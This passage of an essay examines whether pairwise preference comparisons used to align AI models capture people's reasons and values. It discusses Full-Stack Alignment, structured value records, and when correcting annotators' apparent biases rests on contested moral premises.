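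Even so, people can usually agree more easily on a list of plausible accounts than on which account is true. A donor who believes in special obligations and a critic who counts every child equally could both accept a list that includes their two views and leaves out the sadistic one. The worst-case method would then give them a compromise, but the more views they listed, the less that compromise would depend on what the donor had done.

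#### Recording reasons

Comparisons record what people chose but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a basic weakness of using preferences to represent values. Someone who puts work before family makes the same choices whether ambition or pressure from other people drives them. Economists have tried to repair preferences by correcting for bias or excluding choices made under conditions like addiction, but the paper argues that each repair brings in a normative judgment from outside the preferences. It adds that even deciding what to ask people requires a theory of value. To find out whether somebody values integrity, we have to know which questions would reveal it, such as questions about telling the truth when it hurts or keeping a promise under pressure.

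One proposal is to record values in a structured form that includes what the values are for and how they support each other. This would help with the donor, because "A child asked me for help and I didn't want to refuse" and "the photograph upset me" are different reasons for giving the same $20, and a critic of special obligations would have to answer only one of them. It would also help with the smoker, since "it gets me out of the office with people I like" suggests a longer break and not necessarily a cigarette.

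People's stated reasons can be unreliable because people often don't know what moved them. A donor who was swayed by a photograph may sincerely talk about obligation. The structure that Edelman and colleagues propose also needs a rule about what counts as a value. They want to separate things that most people would recognise as values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. This comes close to assuming that addicts do not value their addictions, which a contented smoker would dispute. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, so there is little evidence yet about how often such disputes would arise.

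### When modest premises are enough

Many developers would say this worry is exaggerated. Every method has some premise, including counting all comparisons equally, and the premises people actually use are often ones nearly everyone accepts. On this view, it would be silly to leave a model making mistakes about probability because philosophers can't agree about special obligations.

The reply is strongest for slips that people would correct themselves. An annotator who misreads the question or prefers an answer with an arithmetic error has made a mistake by their own standards. So did Tversky and Kahneman's students, who chose a pair of gambles that was worse in every outcome than the pair they turned down. The premise in these cases is that people want true answers or more money, and we can check it by showing them the mistake. Much of what people ask chatbots is of this kind, so a method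 that relied only on such premises could still do a lot of good.

Textbooks describe the sunk cost fallacy as letting money already spent influence whether to carry on with a project. Treating this as a mistake seems right for most business decisions, but a man who finishes the boat his father started may have reasons other than recovering the money. An answer key that marks him as mistaken assumes that he cares only about what the boat will be worth. Asking him would probably settle whether that is true, but a judging model that reads only a prompt and two answers has no way to do so.

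The reply is weakest for contested moral weights, such as how much a patient's age should count or whether a name creates an obligation. A premise about these seems modest mainly to people who already share it. Showing the annotator the supposed mistake may not help, since he may say that he meant it. A wrong premise also does more harm in a chatbot than in a single adviser, because it shifts everybody's advice in the same direction. If developers decline to reweight comparisons on these questions, the majority's view prevails by default.

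They would also have to decide which questions belong in which group. Horter and colleagues list scope insensitivity, the failure to respond in proportion to the numbers involved, alongside framing and anchoring effects. The term seems to fit a donor who gives $20 for one child and $10 for eight, and under that description he has made an arithmetic error that a judging model could fairly discount. But his choice could also be described as loyalty to a child who asked him for help, and arithmetic can't show that to be an error.
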